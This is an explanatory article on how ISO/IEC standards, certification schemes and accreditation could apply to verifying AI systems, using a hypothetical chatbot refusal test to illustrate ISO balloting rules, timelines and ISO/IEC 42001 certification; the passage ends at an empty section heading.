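# Standards bodies and ISO certification for AI verification methods by 2030

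## What is an ISO certificate, and what could one say about AI?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a Geneva-based federation of national standards bodies that publishes technical standards on subjects from screw threads to quality management. A standard is a document that sets out requirements, guidance or methods for repeated use and that a recognised body has approved by consensus. ISO issues no certificates and forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. Companies that call themselves "ISO certified" get their certificates from outside bodies, many of them commercial firms, which check clients against a standard ISO has published.

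Buyers, regulators and the public now take a developer's word for much of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will and won't do. An independent check would be better evidence. Such a check needs an AI verification method, which is a test, analysis, proof or inspection that establishes whether a system or its developer meets a stated requirement. ISO could publish such a method, but certification based on it, by 2030 or later, would depend on several other organisations.

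### The chain behind a certificate

ISO 9001 is a management system standard, so its requirements cover, for example, how a lift manufacturer runs its processes, not how well its lifts work. Anyone can buy a copy of the standard, but buying a copy doesn't make a firm certified. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) sets out the official vocabulary for certificates. Conformity assessment means showing that something fulfils specified requirements. Certification is one kind, in which the statement comes from a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. A manufacturer that vouches for itself makes only a declaration, and neither statement is a legal guarantee.

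A certification scheme connects the standard to the certificate by setting out what kinds of things can be certified, against which requirements and by which methods. A government department, a trade association or a certification body can own one. The details of a scheme are decisive. The contents list of ISO/IEC's draft guide to schemes, *Conformity assessment* (2025), includes sampling, the use of earlier results, outsourcing, complaints and appeals, and control over how clients use the certificate.

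Under those rules, the certification body gathers and reviews evidence, decides whether to certify the client and, if so, issues the certificate. It then repeats some of the checks at intervals, which is called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the client stops meeting the requirements.

Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, check certification bodies. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body or laboratory is competent for a stated task. It is not compulsory, and ISO says that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. A certificate from an unaccredited body may therefore be sound, but the reader has less evidence that it is.

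According to UKAS, accreditation bodies evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for such bodies, and each signatory then accepts the others' accredited reports and certificates as technically equivalent to its own. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) runs this arrangement worldwide. Its chair explains in *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators on the website of NATA, Australia's accreditation body, that Global ACI replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) on 1 January 2026. The IAF and ILAC marks can stay in use until about January 2029.

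Certifying a product usually also requires a laboratory. SAC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*, a page from Singapore's accreditation body, describes how this works for ENERGY STAR, the American label for efficient appliances. Since the end of 2010, a manufacturer has had to get its product certified before using the label. The certification body needs accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. The testing laboratory needs accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 for the specific test methods that the ENERGY STAR specification requires. Both then apply to the US Environmental Protection Agency for recognition.

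European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition* lists eleven kinds of body that the worldwide arrangement covers and names the standard that applies to each. Six of these kinds of body could work on AI. The right-hand column of the table below is illustrative.

| Kind of body | Standard for that body | What it might do for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Run a test on a chatbot and report the result |
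| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examine an installed system and judge whether its safeguards are in place |
| Management system certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certify how a developer runs its AI work |
| Product certification body | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certify the chatbot |
| Validation or verification body | ISO/IEC 17029 | Confirm a claim that a developer has made |
| Body that certifies persons | ISO/IEC 17024 | Certify that an individual tester is competent |

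Certification moves slowly even when everyone involved knows the process well. ISO and IEC published a revised ISO/IEC 17024 in March 2026. Global ACI (2026) gave accreditation bodies until 1 October 2027 to be ready to assess against it, and set 31 March 2029 as the end of the whole transition. Those are outer limits for replacing an existing standard, and a new AI scheme could go faster or slower, but a three-year transition for a standard published in 2027 would end in 2030.

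### Who writes the documents, and what kinds there are

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does for electrical technology roughly what ISO does for most other fields. Computing concerns both, so they run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. One of its subcommittees, SC 42, writes the international AI standards. JTC 1 proposed SC 42 in 2017, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

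SC 42 shares some working groups with other committees. One, joint with subcommittee 7, which covers software engineering, works on AI testing. Another is joint with CASCO, the ISO committee that writes the 17000-series standards for laboratories and certification bodies. This second group is drafting ISO/IEC 42007, guidance on designing schemes for AI systems, which was open for comment until 3 November 2026 according to *International Standards on AI*, an overview from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). So the people who write AI test methods and the people who write the rules for certifying AI systems mostly work in different groups.

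Their publications also vary in standing. An International Standard has the fullest consensus behind it, and the national bodies approve it by vote. It doesn't have to set product requirements. Certifico's *ISO deliverables*, a reprint of ISO's own guidance, includes test methods, codes of practice and management system standards among its examples, so it would be normal for ISO to publish a verification method.

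A Technical Specification covers a subject that is still under technical development, or one for which an International Standard may be possible later but not yet. It goes through a shorter approval procedure and may contain requirements. One example is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI testing that SC 42 and subcommittee 7 published in November 2025. It contains requirements, which ISO documents mark with the word "shall". A Publicly Available Specification answers an urgent need before full consensus exists. Within six years, ISO must either convert it into an International Standard or withdraw it. A Technical Report is purely informative. It may survey methods or collect cases, but it contains no requirements that anyone could pass or fail.

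The useful distinction for certification is whether a document can contain requirements. A Technical Specification can, so a scheme owner could build on one without waiting for an International Standard, though its text may soon change.

### What "verification" means

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 defines verification as confirmation by objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled. The definition comes from a 2014 software engineering standard. Under it, verification is possible only when requirements have been specified.

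Testing is narrower. A tester follows a procedure to determine some characteristic of a system, and the outcome can be a bare number. It contributes to verification once someone compares the number with a requirement. Validation asks whether the system meets the requirements of a particular intended use. Take a speech recogniser whose specification demands 95% of words correct on studio recordings. If it achieves that, it passes verification, and it may still fail validation for use in a moving ambulance. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation data", meaning data for comparing candidate models during development, which has little to do with any of this.)

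Evaluation is the loosest of these words. AI researchers use it for almost any measurement of what a model can do, with or without a pass mark. The ISO/IEC draft 42119-3 (2025) uses it more narrowly, for methods such as benchmarking and statistical analysis of errors. It groups evaluation with simulation and formal methods under "verification and validation analysis", which it describes as a complement to testing. A benchmark that most researchers would call a test therefore doesn't count as testing in the draft.

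"AI verification" as a phrase has four uses, and people who share the phrase do not always notice that they mean different things.

In its most common sense, which comes from engineering, verification means checking an AI system against requirements, using whatever mix of tests, simulation and review suits the risk. The evidence nearly always comes from a sample of situations, so confidence about other situations depends on how well the evaluators chose the sample.

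To many computer scientists, verification means mathematical proof. The same ISO/IEC draft describes how this can work for a neural network. An engineer writes one formula, α, for the permitted inputs, another, φ, for the network's arithmetic, and a third, β, for acceptable outputs. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, then checks α ∧ φ ∧ ¬β, which is true when a permitted input to this network produces an unacceptable output. If the solver proves that no values satisfy the formula, the network's output is acceptable for every permitted input, which testing could show only by trying them all. If it finds values that do, they are a counterexample. The draft gives the example of an image classifier that must still label a picture of a dog "dog" when the picture becomes slightly darker or lighter.

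Proving properties of deep neural networks can take a lot of computation. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case, and engineers resort to approximations. One family of methods, abstract interpretation, replaces the network with a simpler model that allows for more behaviour than the real one has. Any property proved this way also holds for the real network, but the method may fail to prove some true properties. Somebody also has to write the requirement as a formula, which is far easier for "a slightly darker image" than for "a request for help with a crime".

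Auditors use "verification" in a third sense. In ISO/IEC 17000, it can mean confirming that a claim about something that has already happened is true, while validation concerns the plausibility of claims about the future. An AI developer might announce that its model refused 99.4% of harmful requests in tests last March, and an outside body could confirm this from the records. *Conformity assessment*, a set of guidelines for validation and verification programmes, treats the resulting statement as normally a one-off, with no period of validity and no surveillance afterwards. The statement would be good evidence about March but would not establish how the model behaves in June. Apparently to prevent confusion, 42119-3 notes that ISO/IEC 17029, the standard for such verifiers, uses a similar phrase for a different audience and with a different scope.

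Diplomats use "verification" to mean checking that states keep an agreement, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do for nuclear material. If governments agreed to limit the training of very large AI models, they would want a way to tell whether a data centre had carried out a forbidden training run. The government being checked may be trying to hide what it has done, whereas a firm that applies for a certificate has at least asked to be examined.

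### A chatbot that must refuse

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a customer-service chatbot that must refuse requests for help with making explosives in at least 99% of trials.

That sentence is the requirement. A regulator, a large customer or a scheme owner might set it, and any of them could choose 90% or 99.9% instead without changing the test. ISO/IEC 17007, which guides people who draft such documents, distinguishes requirements for the object, methods for a particular activity such as a test, and rules for the assessment as a whole (ISO/IEC, 2026).

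The method is everything needed to get from the chatbot to a percentage. It must specify where the requests come from, which languages they are in, and whether they include disguised ones ("my grandmother used to tell me how..."). It must also specify who judges the replies, and whether a reply that refuses and then gives half the recipe counts as a refusal. It must fix the arithmetic too. If the rule simply requires at least 990 refusals in 1,000 independent trials, a chatbot whose true refusal rate is 98.5% would pass about 12% of the time by luck, and one at exactly 99% would fail about 42% of the time. A stricter rule might demand 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 99%. That takes 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05, or 473 trials with at most one failure. Without a standard method, two laboratories could pick different rules and disagree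 about the same chatbot even if neither made a mistake.

To accredit a laboratory as competent, an accreditation body would want to see that its staff can run this particular method, keep the chatbot's settings constant, grade replies consistently and produce results that another laboratory could reproduce. Accreditation would not show whether the chatbot is any good, because a competent laboratory could report a result of either 93% or 99.5%.

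The certificate covers one release of the chatbot, meaning a specific model with its hidden instructions and filters. If the company switches to a newer model the next month, the certificate no longer describes the product customers use, unless the scheme requires a new test or defines which changes are too small to matter. This problem hardly arises for a fridge, but for AI products that change every few weeks, the rules on updates may be the hardest part of the scheme to write.

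"ISO certification for AI verification methods" therefore conflates two acts by different bodies. A committee can standardize the refusal test, and a certification body can certify the chatbot. The certification body can base its certificate on the standard test only if a scheme names the test, someone has set the 99% threshold, and a competent laboratory is available to run the test.

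## How does a proposal become an ISO standard?

An International Standard passes through up to seven stages: preliminary, proposal, preparatory, committee, enquiry, approval and publication. The rules are in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. ISO/IEC (2026) published a new edition on 1 July 2026, which took effect on 5 October. JTC 1, the parent of SC 42, used to have its own supplement, but all ISO and IEC committees now follow one set of procedures.

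Suppose Britain's national standards body wants SC 42 to standardize the chatbot refusal test. The British body would have to find allies in other countries, get experts to agree on a text, and win one or two worldwide votes before a deadline.

### Getting the project accepted

If nobody is yet sure what the test should look like, SC 42 can open a preliminary work item. This optional stage suits subjects too immature for target dates, and it gives people time to write an outline or a first draft. Opening one takes a simple majority of the P-members voting. P-members are the national bodies that take an active part in a committee and must vote. SC 42 can't create a working group just for preliminary work, so the item has to go to an existing working group or an ad hoc one. The item lapses automatically after 24 months without a formal proposal.

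A new work item proposal can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, an outside organisation in "category A" liaison with the committee, the technical management board (which oversees the committees) or the chief executive of ISO or IEC. An AI company or university with a good test can't submit a proposal itself and must persuade one of these eligible proposers to do so.

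The proposer writes a title, a scope and a case for the standard, explains how the project fits the committee's business plan, nominates a project leader, and attaches a draft or at least an outline. If the attachment includes copyrighted material, as a collection of test prompts well might, the proposer must get written permission for ISO or IEC to use it. ISO and IEC also suggest stating whether the document is meant to support conformity assessment or only to give guidance. Anyone who wants certificates based on the method has reason to settle this in the proposal, because expanding the scope later takes a two-thirds vote.

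The committee's chair and secretariat should take no more than two weeks to check the proposal. They then send it to the P-members for a 12-week ballot, which the chair can shorten to eight weeks after consulting the proposer and the central office in Geneva. To pass, the proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. At least five of those in favour, or four if the committee has 16 or fewer P-members, must also name experts who will work on the draft. A committee can set this minimum higher.

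Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without a written justification, though the secretariat isn't allowed to judge whether a justification is any good. So in a committee with 30 P-members, a proposal with 12 votes in favour, 5 against and 13 abstentions would succeed (12 out of 17 is 71%), as long as five of the 12 supply experts. A fairly small group of interested countries can start a project if most of the others are indifferent.

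Finding experts may be harder than winning the vote. If a proposal is approved but too few experts commit to work on it, the proposer can ask for another four-week ballot to collect commitments. When very few P-members have the necessary knowledge, the committee can ask the technical management board to accept fewer experts than usual. This exception might help with a specialised method such as formal proof for neural networks.

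Much of the advice online predates these rules. *Voting and membership in ISO*, an undated ISO page, still gives a simple majority as the threshold for proposals. If all 30 P-members voted, a proposal would need 16 votes in favour under the old rule and 20 under the current one.

### Writing the draft

An accepted project goes to a working group, which writes the working draft. Previously, a project could belong directly to a committee instead. In a circular to its committees, ISO (2026) gave them until April 2027 to move all such projects into working groups and said it would cancel any not moved by then.

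P-members and liaison organisations appoint experts to the group. Those from P-members act in a personal capacity, so a British expert can argue against the British position. For the refusal test, the group would have to settle details such as what counts as a refusal. The stage has no separate time limit and lasts until the group reaches consensus. If the project misses its target dates and too few countries still support it, the committee has to cancel it.

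The text then goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. P-members and O-members (observers, who may comment but have no vote on committee business) normally get eight weeks to send comments, and the chair can allow up to 16. The committee must respond to every comment. Within four weeks of the deadline, the secretariat compiles the comments and proposes either to discuss them at a meeting, to circulate a revised draft, or to move on to the enquiry stage. If it proposes one of the last two and at least two P-members disagree within eight weeks, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting.

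This continues until the committee abandons or defers the project, or the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus doesn't require unanimity.

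Much depends on how the chair interprets "sustained" and "important part". An objection counts as sustained only if it appears in the minutes of meetings, an important part of a concerned interest maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee agrees on. The leadership decides case by case what the concerned interests are. If testing laboratories in several countries kept insisting that they couldn't reproduce one another's results with the draft refusal test, the chair would probably have to treat that as sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it. If that failed, the chair could record the opposition and carry on, because sustained opposition is not a veto. An idiosyncratic complaint from one expert would probably just be recorded in the minutes.

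If the chair is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting may be enough to move it forward. The chair can also skip the committee draft after the working group's convenor or project leader has consulted the experts. Until October 2026, the committee had to make that decision. Skipping the draft saves months, but countries outside the working group would then first see the text when they had to vote on it. This seems unwise for a test whose design is still in dispute.

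### The two votes on the text

At the enquiry stage, every national body may vote, whether or not it belongs to the committee. In a joint committee such as JTC 1, each country has one vote. Voting lasts 12 weeks. A country that finds the draft unacceptable must vote against it and give technical reasons. It can't make a vote in favour conditional on changes to the text.

The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.

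Suppose the P-members vote 21 to 9 for the refusal test and the other national bodies vote 8 to 2. Among the P-members, 70% are in favour, which is enough. But 11 of all 40 votes (27.5%) are negative, which is too many, so the draft fails.

If one opponent had voted yes instead, 10 of 40 votes would have been negative, exactly a quarter, and the draft would have passed. One opponent abstaining would not have been enough, since 10 of 39 is 25.6%. If all 11 opponents had still voted no, the draft would have needed four more yes votes from countries that hadn't voted.

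The quarter rule is often harder to satisfy than the two-thirds rule. When nobody outside the committee votes, the draft in effect needs three-quarters of the P-members. A 20 to 10 split among P-members meets the two-thirds rule exactly, but the draft still needs at least ten favourable votes from other countries, and more if any of those countries vote against it. The proposers of a contested AI test would therefore benefit from talking to national bodies that have never sent anyone to SC 42.

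After the vote, the working group normally goes through the comments, and the chair decides what happens next. If the draft passed and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passed but needs technical changes, the chair can send it to a final vote or hold one more eight-week enquiry vote. A failed draft can go to a new eight-week vote after revision, return to the committee for comments, or become a draft Technical Specification. The committee can also cancel it. Two P-members who object to the chair's decision within eight weeks can force a discussion at a meeting.

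The final draft gets a six-week vote (two months, according to the undated ISO page) with the same two thresholds. Nobody can make technical changes at this point, and the committee keeps any comments for the next revision. If the final draft fails, the committee can rework and resubmit it, publish a Technical Specification instead, or cancel the project. If it passes, the central office has six weeks to publish it.

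A P-member of SC 42 that loses a vote can still appeal to JTC 1 within eight weeks if it believes the subcommittee broke the rules or acted against the interests of trade, safety, health or the environment. Further appeals go to the technical management board and then to the governing board. Appeals against decisions on proposals and drafts are admissible only if they raise a question of principle or if the content could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote, so an appeal is more likely to delay publication than to stop the drafting.

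Patents can also hold a standard back. If the method relies on a patented technique, the proposer must ask the owner to state that it is willing to license the technique worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Without that statement, the standard can be published only with special permission from the governing board.

A standard can still change after publication. Each document carries a stability date, until which users can expect it to stay unchanged, and for a first edition this is at most five years away. The committee can start a revision earlier, but the revised text has to go through drafting and voting again. A formal correction can fix a mistake but can't update outdated material. This is awkward for an AI test because the tricks people use to get past a chatbot's safeguards may change within months. For documents that need frequent changes, ISO/IEC allow a committee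 to ask for a maintenance agency or to publish the standard as a database under separate procedures. The refusal test could keep its prompts in such a database and include only the stable parts, such as the sampling and grading rules, in the main text.

### How much time the rules leave

A project has 36 months from its entry in the committee's work programme to reach the approval stage. If it doesn't, the central office cancels it automatically. The office also cancels a project that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before the limit, normally by month 30. An International Standard can get a single extension of up to 12 months.

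The table adds up the standard ballot periods and the longest handling times the Directives permit, for a project with one committee draft and a final vote.

| Step | Weeks | Within the 36 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the proposal | 2 | No |
| Proposal ballot | 12 | No |
| Reporting the result | 6 | No |
| Comments on the committee draft | 8 | Yes |
| Compiling the comments | 4 | Yes |
| Preparing the enquiry draft | 16 | Yes |
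| Enquiry vote | 12 | Yes |
| Preparing the final draft | 16 | Yes |
| Sending out the final draft | 12 | No |
| Final vote | 6 | No |
| Publication | 6 | No |
| **Total** | **100** | **56** |

Ballots and consultation take 38 of the 100 weeks. The other 62 are the maximum time allowed for office work, and an efficient secretariat could save many of those weeks.

Thirty-six months is about 156 weeks. Subtracting the 56 that fall within the limit leaves 100 weeks, or about 23 months, for writing the working draft, holding meetings and resolving comments. A second committee draft could take 24 of those weeks (12 to prepare it, eight for comments and four to compile them), leaving the experts about 17 months.

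A project that reaches the enquiry stage on the last permitted day may also have too little time to meet the next deadline. It has six months, or 26 weeks, to reach the approval stage, but the vote takes 12 weeks and the secretariat may take another 16 to prepare the final text. A committee that used all of that time would miss the deadline by two weeks.

A project that used every permitted week would take about 200 weeks, or three years and ten months, from submission of the proposal to publication. A proposal submitted at the start of January 2027 would become a standard around the beginning of November 2030. The extension could push that to late 2031, and two years of preliminary work beforehand would push it later still. A committee with an excellent draft could hold an eight-week proposal ballot, skip the committee draft and pass the enquiry vote without technical changes, which would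 take only 20 weeks of voting. However, an AI safety test seems unlikely to draw so few objections.

Interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories apply the same draft method to the same thing and compare their results, does not count towards the 36 months. For example, five laboratories might run the refusal test on one fixed release of a chatbot. If their results ranged from 96% to 99.6%, the draft would probably be leaving too much to each laboratory's judgement. The committee's manager can ask for the project to go on hold during this work, and the committee reviews the pause at each plenary meeting. The testing still delays publication, but the exemption is valuable for verification methods because a committee short of time would otherwise be tempted to skip the trial that shows whether a method works when other people use it.

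Some participants expect the deadlines to have bad side effects. *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* (2026) is a commentary on the website of IsecT, a firm that is a long-time member of SC 27, the JTC 1 subcommittee for information security. It predicts that some standards will be less polished because committees won't have time to resolve every comment. The time limits might also discourage ambitious projects whose aims are unclear at the start, and a national body that dislikes a project could draw it into side issues until time runs out.

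These are one person's predictions from before the rules took effect. The danger of stalling seems real, since a committee has to answer every comment and two P-members can force a meeting, but the chair can overrule persistent objectors during drafting. The same commenter wrongly assumes that the 36-month limit applies only to full International Standards. It also covers Technical Specifications and Technical Reports, which can't get the extension.

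### When a lesser document is the better choice

A Technical Specification begins with the same kind of proposal and working draft as an International Standard, but it skips the enquiry stage, and the committee draft is optional. The P-members then vote for eight weeks, and two-thirds of those voting must approve. Countries outside the committee do not vote, and the quarter rule does not apply. The refusal test that failed with 29 votes to 11 would pass as a Technical Specification, because 21 of the 30 P-members supported it.

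That makes a Technical Specification attractive for a method that is ready for use but likely to change, or one with strong support in the committee but too many opponents elsewhere. The committee can later start converting the specification into an International Standard by a two-thirds vote of the P-members voting. The text then still has to pass the enquiry vote.

One drawback of Technical Specifications is that ISO/IEC permit competing ones, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. SC 42 could end up with two refusal tests that give different results for the same chatbot. An International Standard also carries more weight in trade, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status. A government that wanted to write a test into law would have good reason to wait for an International Standard.

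A Publicly Available Specification is even easier to approve because it needs only a simple majority of the P-members voting, so 16 votes to 14 would be enough. A committee can write one as a forerunner to an International Standard, in which case it must find the usual number of experts, or it can adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. The chair can start the eight-week ballot to adopt one this way without a committee decision. Outside documents proposed as International Standards have a separate Adoption Process. Committees can no longer convert a draft that has failed an enquiry or final vote into a Publicly Available Specification, as ISO explained in its circular.

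A Publicly Available Specification is weakest as a basis for certification. It may contain requirements, but ISO's 2016 booklet *Conformity assessment for standards writers* advises against using one alone to set the requirements for internationally accepted conformity assessment, because it doesn't come from a consensus process. For the refusal test, a Publicly Available Specification would be a reasonable way to get laboratories trying the method quickly. A scheme owner who wanted other countries to accept the certificates would be better off with a Technical Specification.

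### What the text may say about certification

Part 2 of the Directives, which covers the drafting of standards, limits what a committee can write about certification. Under its "neutrality principle", which the 2016 booklet quotes and explains, a committee must write its requirements so that a manufacturer, a buyer or an independent body could each assess whether something meets them. The committee may add requirements about the assessment itself only where they are necessary for repeatable and reproducible results.

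The clause numbers in ISO's booklet are out of date, but the principle of neutrality towards the parties performing the assessment still applies. ISO/IEC (2026) list it as the second principle in the new edition of their drafting guidance, ISO/IEC 17007.

The refusal test could therefore specify the number of trials, the choice of prompts, the grading of replies and the pass mark, but it could not require any particular party, such as an accredited laboratory, to do the testing. A developer could buy the standard, run the test itself and truthfully declare that its chatbot had passed. Customers and the public would be assured of an independent check only if a law, a contract or a certification scheme required one. The committee also may not make conformity depend on a quality management standard such as ISO 9001.

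Within those limits, the committee can and should be very specific about the test. ISO advises standards writers, drawing on the 2009 edition of ISO/IEC 17007, to describe how to choose and prepare samples, what data to record, the limits for acceptance and rejection, and how much measurement uncertainty to tolerate. If the order of the tests can affect the results, the document should fix the order. ISO wrote this advice with physical products in mind, but it carries over well to testing a chatbot. The samples would be the prompts, and the order would matter if the chatbot remembered earlier parts of a conversation.

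A committee that also wants to write rules for certification bodies must first consult CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, or its IEC counterpart. Those rules belong in a separate document, or in a part of the standard that people can apply separately, and they must build on the general standards for certification bodies and laboratories. For greenhouse gases, the committee on environmental management invited CASCO into a joint working group, which wrote ISO 14065, the requirements for bodies that validate and verify emissions claims. SC 42 is following the same pattern with its draft guidance on AI schemes, ISO/IEC 42007.

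Even then, ISO would not run the resulting scheme. IEC runs certification schemes, including one for electrical products and one for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, but ISO wrote in 2016 that it had no plans to do the same.

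## What does certification to ISO/IEC 42001 show?

ISO does not certify organisations itself, but companies can already get a certificate based on one of its AI standards, ISO/IEC 42001. SC 42 wrote the standard, and ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. Like ISO 9001, it is a management system standard, so the certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work. Both a company that develops chatbots and an airport that only buys them can get the certificate.

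### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services. The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Staff then assess the risks, decide how to treat them and set objectives. The organisation must also monitor its performance, carry out internal audits, hold management reviews and correct any problems. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits these requirements into 159 audit questions, so meeting the standard takes considerable work.

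Risk assessment and impact assessment are separate duties. Risk assessment covers whatever could stop a company from meeting its own AI objectives. For the company whose chatbot must refuse to help with explosives, that could be a lawsuit. Impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society, including anyone a bomb might injure.

An annex lists controls, or measures for dealing with the risks. RiskProfs, a consultancy, counts 38 of them under nine objectives. The controls in AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which compares them with a Singaporean testing framework, include a process for reporting concerns and documentation of the data and computing resources behind an AI system. An organisation doesn't have to use every control. It records which ones apply, and why it left out the others, in its Statement of Applicability.

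The most important control for verification is A.6.2.4, "AI system verification and validation". Cyberday's *A.6.2.4*, a software vendor's paraphrase, describes documented procedures for verification and validation, with criteria for how and when to use them. The control doesn't prescribe a test, a sample size or a pass mark. The rest of the standard likewise "avoids specific guidance on management processes", according to its introduction, and leaves organisations free to draw on other standards, accepted frameworks and their own experience.

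Suppose one developer tests its chatbot before each release with 5,000 disguised requests in 20 languages, and requires it to refuse 99% of them. Another uses 50 plain requests in English and requires 80%. Both could satisfy the control if they had written down the procedure, justified it from their risk assessment and followed it. An auditor might well challenge the second company's justification, but couldn't cite a numerical minimum in the standard that the company had failed to meet.

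NIST, the US standards agency, compared a late draft of the standard with its own framework for managing AI risks. It matched the guidance on this control to a practice in which organisations arrange to test AI, identify incidents and share information. That practice also does not specify what result a test should produce.

### The supporting standards

ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing the impact of an AI system. Both can help an organisation meet the corresponding clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. Neither contains requirements, so an organisation cannot be certified against them.

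*Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from the British certification body ISOQAR, lists the topics of an impact assessment from the draft of ISO/IEC 42005. They include intended and unintended uses, data quality, the languages and places where the system will run, and the ways it could fail or people could misuse it. ISOQAR advises clients to compare the results with established thresholds and to draw up an action plan if the system misses them. For the chatbot, the threshold could be 99% refusals, but the company would usually choose it.

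The third supporting document, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certification bodies. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic received their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before then. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates credible certification only from the second half of 2025, when the new rules were in place. That may be too harsh, since accreditation bodies were already checking certifiers in 2024, but the earlier certificates rest on less specific rules.

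India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of these rules in a checklist for certification bodies, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI and of auditing, but knowledge of the particular technology and of the controls can be spread across the team. The team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system.

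A certification body can't sell its clients advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It can't do their internal audits either, even under another name. Its auditors can point out room for improvement but can't recommend specific solutions.

National and regional bodies have also adopted ISO/IEC 42001. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) made it an Indian standard without changing the text, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists a European edition from 2026. However, a different standard, EN 18286, covers quality management under the EU's AI Act.

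### From application to surveillance

A company that wants the certificate applies to a certification body, stating the scope it wants, the sites and processes involved, any outsourced work that could affect the result, and whether a consultant helped build the management system. The certification body reviews the application, checks that it has suitable auditors, and accepts or declines.

The scope of a certificate can be narrow. One of ISOQAR's sample scopes covers only the use of a single hosted platform, by one group of sales and marketing managers, to check and report sales data. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, but a company certified under that sample scope could still run dozens of other AI systems outside it. A customer who doesn't read the scope may rely on a certificate that doesn't cover the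 system they use.

Next, the certification body works out how long the audit will take, using the method in a mandatory annex to ISO/IEC 42006. The method starts from the number of people involved in the AI work. These rows come from a table of the resulting auditor days published by Sensiba, an audit firm.

| People involved in AI | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
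|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

A "producer" here is responsible for the whole life cycle, from design to deployment. The headcount includes contractors, and part-time work counts as a fraction of a full-time job. Audit time grows much more slowly than headcount. A producer with ten people gets half an auditor day per person, while one with 175 gets about 0.07 of a day per person, or roughly 36 minutes if a day is eight hours. The certification body adjusts these figures for factors such as complexity and risk, but a team that trains a small fraud detector and an equally large team that trains a powerful general-purpose model start from the same figure.

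The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the documents, the design of the management system and the client's readiness. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, another certification body, gives two days as the usual length of this visit. The auditors write a report, and the certification body reviews it before going ahead.

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the management system works in practice. One aim, according to ISO/IEC 42006, is to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The auditors must interview people, observe activities, and review documents and records. They must also tell the client that they check only samples and can therefore miss things. They may use other methods, but they aren't required to test the model. In the chatbot example, they would probably ask for the refusal test procedure, pick a few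 releases and look for the records. If the company had shipped a release with 97% refusals when its own minimum was 99%, that would be a finding, unless its procedures allowed an exception and someone had approved it.

A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. The certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity before it grants the certificate. If that takes more than six months after stage 2, the auditors have to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the client only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. The auditors recommend whether to grant the certificate, but other people in the certification body decide.

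The certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body must carry out the first surveillance audit within 12 months of the certification decision, and at least one in every calendar year except the year of recertification. In these audits, it reviews complaints, internal audits, changes and earlier nonconformities, but doesn't necessarily re-examine the whole management system. It can also audit at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint.

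Between audits, the client has to report changes that could affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, the departure of key managers or technical staff, and major changes to processes, but not the release of a new model. A developer that releases a new chatbot every month could therefore replace it 12 times between two audits and keep its certificate, as long as it followed its procedures for each release.

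### Who has certificates

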